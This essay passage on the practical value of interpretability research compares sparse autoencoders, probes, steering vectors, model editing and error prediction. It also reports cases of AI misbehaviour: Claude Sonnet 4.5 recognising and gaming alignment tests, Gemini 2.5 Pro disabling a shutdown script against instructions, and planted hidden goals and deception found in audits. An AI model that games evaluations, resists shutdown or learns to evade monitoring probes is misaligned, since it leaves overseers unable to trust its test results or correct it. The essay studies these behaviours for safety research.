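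With these labels, the autoencoders came close to the AxBench results for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, but they still did worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours the autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that had a good feature and took LoRA's results from the original benchmark. Using labelled data also gives up the autoencoder's main advantage, its ability to find features without labels. Someone who already has labelled data, such as a thousand posts tagged "baseball", can compute the difference of averages directly.

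Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That may matter to someone studying what features represent, but it matters much less to someone who wants a poem about baseball, since the model has already been trained and writing a prompt takes little effort.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reached a similar conclusion from its own work. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, though it was unclear what a smaller error was useful for. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe using a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false.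 Results on making models forget information were also poor. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, add that autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In Tatsat and Shater's later work on monitors for tool calls, plain probes were also more accurate than probes on features.

Autoencoders have done better on some narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which autoencoders gave the best available trade-off between stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns) in code and preserving its other abilities. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes PISCES, a method for erasing a concept from a model's weights. PISCES uses an autoencoder to find the concept's features, finds the vectors in the MLP layers that activate them, and rewrites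 those vectors with the features reversed. This reduced accuracy on the erased concepts almost to the level of guessing and affected other knowledge less than competing methods did. The review warns that particular prompts may still recover some of the erased knowledge.

Google DeepMind concludes that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person. Once researchers know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it and using simpler tools.

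### A model that recognised its tests

The best-known practical success of recent years used one of those simpler tools. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and it chose the most ethical action to pass. When a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases.

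This meets the standard of Orgad and colleagues, because the result changed what Anthropic could conclude from its pre-release tests. Prompting is also a poor substitute here, since a sentence assuring the model that the situation is real could look like part of a test.

The 8% figure shows that 0% was misleading, but it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The tests used situations designed to elicit misbehavior, and subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness that it was being tested.

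No toy-task explanation contributed to this result. The team needed only a direction in Sonnet 4.5's activations that changes when the model recognises a test, not an account of how it recognises one. Sparse autoencoders were no better than the plain vector here, although one hope for them was that they would supply cleaner directions. The result is therefore good evidence that access to a model's internals can be useful, but not good evidence that a circuit would have helped.

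*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that steering vectors computed from one dataset often become weaker on related tasks, and that they fail without warning. An evaluator might therefore see a low rate of misbehaviour and take it as a good sign when the vector has stopped working.

### Audits with and without access to the internals

Auditors do not know in advance what is wrong with a model. Researchers simulated this by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking teams who did not know the goal to find it. The teams used different techniques, which made it possible to compare the techniques, and Google DeepMind counts the recovery of the hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. The review also cites a 2024 study that detected deceptive behaviour from a model's activations, although ordinary tests could miss it. In both cases, researchers had planted the behaviour,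 and a goal that develops during ordinary training might leave a less distinct trace.

AI agents can now run audits too, choosing their own prompts and analysis tools. One such tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises a 2026 comparison in which tools like this gave auditing agents no clear advantage over working from the audited model's inputs and outputs. The review describes making internal tools useful to agents as an open problem.

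Sometimes a model's outputs are enough to explain its behavior. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in an experiment. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. It could see the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when the researchers had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

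The team began with the simplest method, reading the chain of thought. It suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took precedence over everything else, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations.

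A chain of thought can omit what influenced a model, so reading it would not have been enough. Here the researchers used it to form hypotheses and tested one by changing the prompt. Activation patching follows the same logic but changes the model's internal activations instead of the prompt.

### Where explanations have led to repairs

For multi-step tasks, the repairs from earlier sections mostly have not beaten simpler methods in a fair comparison. Back-patching corrected answers to two-step questions when researchers could try every pair of layers, and copying arithmetic neurons between formats required a run that had already succeeded. Steering Qwen3-8B's tool decisions worked about as well as adjusting its output scores. The probe that signaled when agents should skip a tool beat prompting, but using it did not require explaining how an agent decides.

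Model editing has a closer connection to explanations. A method called ROME changes a single fact in a model and decides where to make the change by tracing how the model recalls it:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The capital of France is", and the researchers record its activations.
2. They add noise to the input so that the model can no longer produce the answer.
3. They restore the original output of one MLP layer at a time and look for the layer that does most to bring the answer back.
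4. They make a small change to that layer's weights, so that the same prompt now leads to a different answer.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, early versions of the editing method considerably damaged models' general abilities, but more recent versions have largely reduced the damage. The explanation behind the method comes from prompts with short answers. An edit can also leave two-step answers unchanged if the model has stored them as shortcuts.

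One explanation from small models may have had a larger effect by influencing the design of new ones. Orgad and colleagues report that the discovery of induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, directly influenced Mamba. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that updates a running memory instead of looking back at the whole text. Older models of that type had no mechanism for copying patterns from their context, and Mamba's designers added a way to select what stays in memory.

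The explanation of induction heads was useful although it was far from complete. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate, researchers estimated that replacing an induction head with code that only does induction would recover just 10% to 20% of what the head contributes. An engineer who wanted to rely on these heads in an existing model would need to know about the rest, but a designer could give a new architecture the same ability without that knowledge.

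### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation should also help someone predict what a model will do next. Researchers routinely use prediction to test descriptions of features. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it, and another uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new text. Accurate predictions support the description, but they provide little evidence about the model's behaviour, because the feature may not affect the output.

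Orgad and colleagues cite evidence that giving users an explanation does not reliably improve their decisions, and argue that any method meant for users should have to pass a test with them.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a known mechanism can predict when a model will be wrong. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including the indirect-object task. On that task, their simplified algorithm has the model work out whether the right name came first or second, then output the name in that position. They predicted errors in three steps:

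1. On familiar prompts, they searched the residual stream for the part that holds the position. They trained this search so that swapping the part between two prompts changes the answer as the algorithm says it should.
2. They ran the model on an unfamiliar prompt, for example one with names from another language, and copied its position signal into several familiar prompts.
3. If the signal stood for "second", the model should now output the second name in the familiar prompts. The more reliably it did so, the more confident they were that its answer to the unfamiliar prompt was right.

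They compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method on five of their ten tests with unfamiliar prompts.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Model's own confidence | Probe | Copied variable |
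|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, another language | 98% to 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Is a price within a range, another currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Factual recall, another language | 90% to 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 90% to 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| General-knowledge exam, distracting text added | 65% to 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

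Copying the variable performed best on eight of the ten tests, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, and on the exam questions the model's own confidence scored slightly higher (0.81 against 0.79).

An explanation from a toy task was useful in practice here. The outline of the algorithm carried over from GPT-2 to Llama, but the individual heads did not, so Huang and colleagues had to search for the position signal again. When an unfamiliar prompt stops the model from computing the position properly, the explanation no longer describes what the model is doing, and their method treats this mismatch as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

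Some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it gets the answer wrong. The result also depends on being able to recognise the answer in the model's text. On the price task, the method scored 0.86 with a rule for doing this and 0.62 without it, no better than the model's own confidence.

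The method is harder to apply to less uniform tasks. The exam covers subjects from international law to abstract algebra, and its questions share only the multiple-choice format. None of the five tasks involves long written reasoning. To predict where a 4,000-token solution will go wrong, researchers would need to know which variables matter at each step, and the model generates those steps as it writes.

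A company could use predictions of this kind to send a question to a stronger model or a person when the first model is likely to fail. Orgad and colleagues cite a system that routed questions according to uncertainty and matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost. A mechanism is worth finding for this purpose if it predicts failures better than the model's confidence does.

### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

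Experiences like these led Google DeepMind's team to give up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that should show whether they are making progress. They then try the method that takes the least effort first, whether or not it uses the model's internals.

The main argument for testing explanations on scored tasks is that researchers easily fool themselves. An explanation can be elegant but wrong, and a poor score can reveal the error. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that a true insight may still be useless, so the task must also represent something people care about. His team gives its own work on autoencoders as an example.

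The team does not rule out projects driven by curiosity, but it advises setting a time limit, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the findings help. It also advises against starting with toy models or GPT-2 small, because they are so different from current systems that a researcher may study quirks that do not generalise. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only responds when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every lie from a model that lies competently.

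David Bau, whose laboratory studies how language models represent facts and functions, replied to the team in *In Defense of Curiosity* (December 2025). He uses the example of Venetian glassmakers, who were making excellent spectacles in 1600. Lenses were later used in spyglasses, which were valuable for spotting ships. Galileo pointed a spyglass at the sky and found moons orbiting Jupiter. A committee that funded only better spectacles or earlier warning of ships would have had no reason to fund Galileo's observations.

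Bau does not object to practical work, and his own laboratory does some of it. But he argues that AI is the first intelligence besides our own that researchers can take apart and inspect at every step. Experiments can now address questions that used to belong to philosophy, such as what it means to think or to believe something. For that purpose, it doesn't matter if a method performs worse than a prompt on a steering benchmark.

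A reader objected that Galileo hoped to settle a long argument about whether the Earth moves and was not idly curious, and Bau revised his text to say so. This brings the two sides closer. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, but thinks that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. The experiments described so far cannot settle how researchers should divide their time.

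Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding on more practical grounds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger to see a program's state directly, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. If two hypotheses about a model predict the same behaviour, such as that it is honest or only pretending to be, looking inside may be the only way to decide between them. Future AI will also differ from current models, and a fix is more likely to survive the change if people know why it works.

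Gao argues that ambitious research does have a way to measure progress. He proposes, for example, replacing a model's activations with values predicted from an explanation and checking that the model performs as well as before. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests that he and others can devise, so there is plenty of room to improve, and researchers can start with weaker tests and work up.

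As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit with circuits in models his team trained to have very few connections. The indirect-object circuit has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In his team's models, about six channels and neurons account for behaviours of similar complexity, and a person can often understand such a circuit in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is difficult because these models are new and were built to be simple, but he expects that the method could be extended to existing models.

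A commenter replying to Gao argues that no human could hold a full explanation of a large model in mind, because the model contains so much detail about the world. Looking up only the relevant part does not help, because a researcher who wanted to be certain of an answer would have to check that no other part of the model changes it. This is also a problem in practice, since backup heads take over when researchers remove the main ones. The commenter asks how researchers' work would differ from the pragmatic kind if they settled for explanations that are merely better than guesswork.

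Another commenter defends Gao by pointing to a limit of simple signals such as probes. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, they may teach the model to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. A deeper explanation could let them correct the cause of the deception instead.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the aim of finding short explanations for large neural networks. They argue that these networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of weak interactions. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a short explanation of a model that takes up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model could presumably do the same thing. They conclude that any explanation short enough to understand must leave out unusual cases, which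 are often the dangerous ones.

They support this with examples from past research. In one, researchers at DeepMind spent months in 2023 studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did a single task. They found a group of components that seemed to carry it out, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another, a neuron in the language model BERT appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different dataset.

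These examples are fair, and they match what researchers later found when they reworded the prompts for a circuit. But the argument from complexity proves less than Hendrycks and Hiscott want it to, because it only rules out a short explanation of everything a model does, and people who look for induction heads or a position signal are not trying to explain everything. Huang and colleagues got useful warnings from one variable on one task. Unusual cases are less of a problem for someone who checks whether an explanation still holds in them than for someone who assumes it does.

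The participants in the 2023 debate tried to work out how complete an explanation would have to be. One estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, would account only for what GPT-3.5 could do. Everything that made GPT-4 more capable, and possibly more dangerous, could be in the missing 2%. At the time, one of the best explanations of a single attention head in GPT-2 small covered 77% of its effect, or 30% to 40% in a more specific version. Another participant replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything. If so, researchers could study those cases directly without first explaining the other 98%.

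Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting at a higher level, with representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. The vector that revealed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is one such tool, so recent evidence seems to support their advice. But these vectors can also lose their effect on new tasks, and they don't explain when this will happen.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* does not favor either the pragmatic or the ambitious approach overall. It predicts that the pragmatic approach will have an effect sooner, and that the ambitious one will be harder for a deceptive model to defeat, if it can be made to work at all. Training the tools to trace circuits across the layers of a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours. Even thorough work may need revision. After researchers published an explanation of how small networks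 learn a family of mathematical operations, a second group showed that it was incomplete, and a third showed that both groups' explanations were incomplete.

The review calls the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested" and lists the lack of shared evaluation standards among the field's most pressing problems. In the meantime, it recommends that researchers state how much of a model they have examined. For example, an auditor who finds no circuit for deception in the highest-scoring tenth of a model's connections should report that none was found among those connections, not that the model has none.
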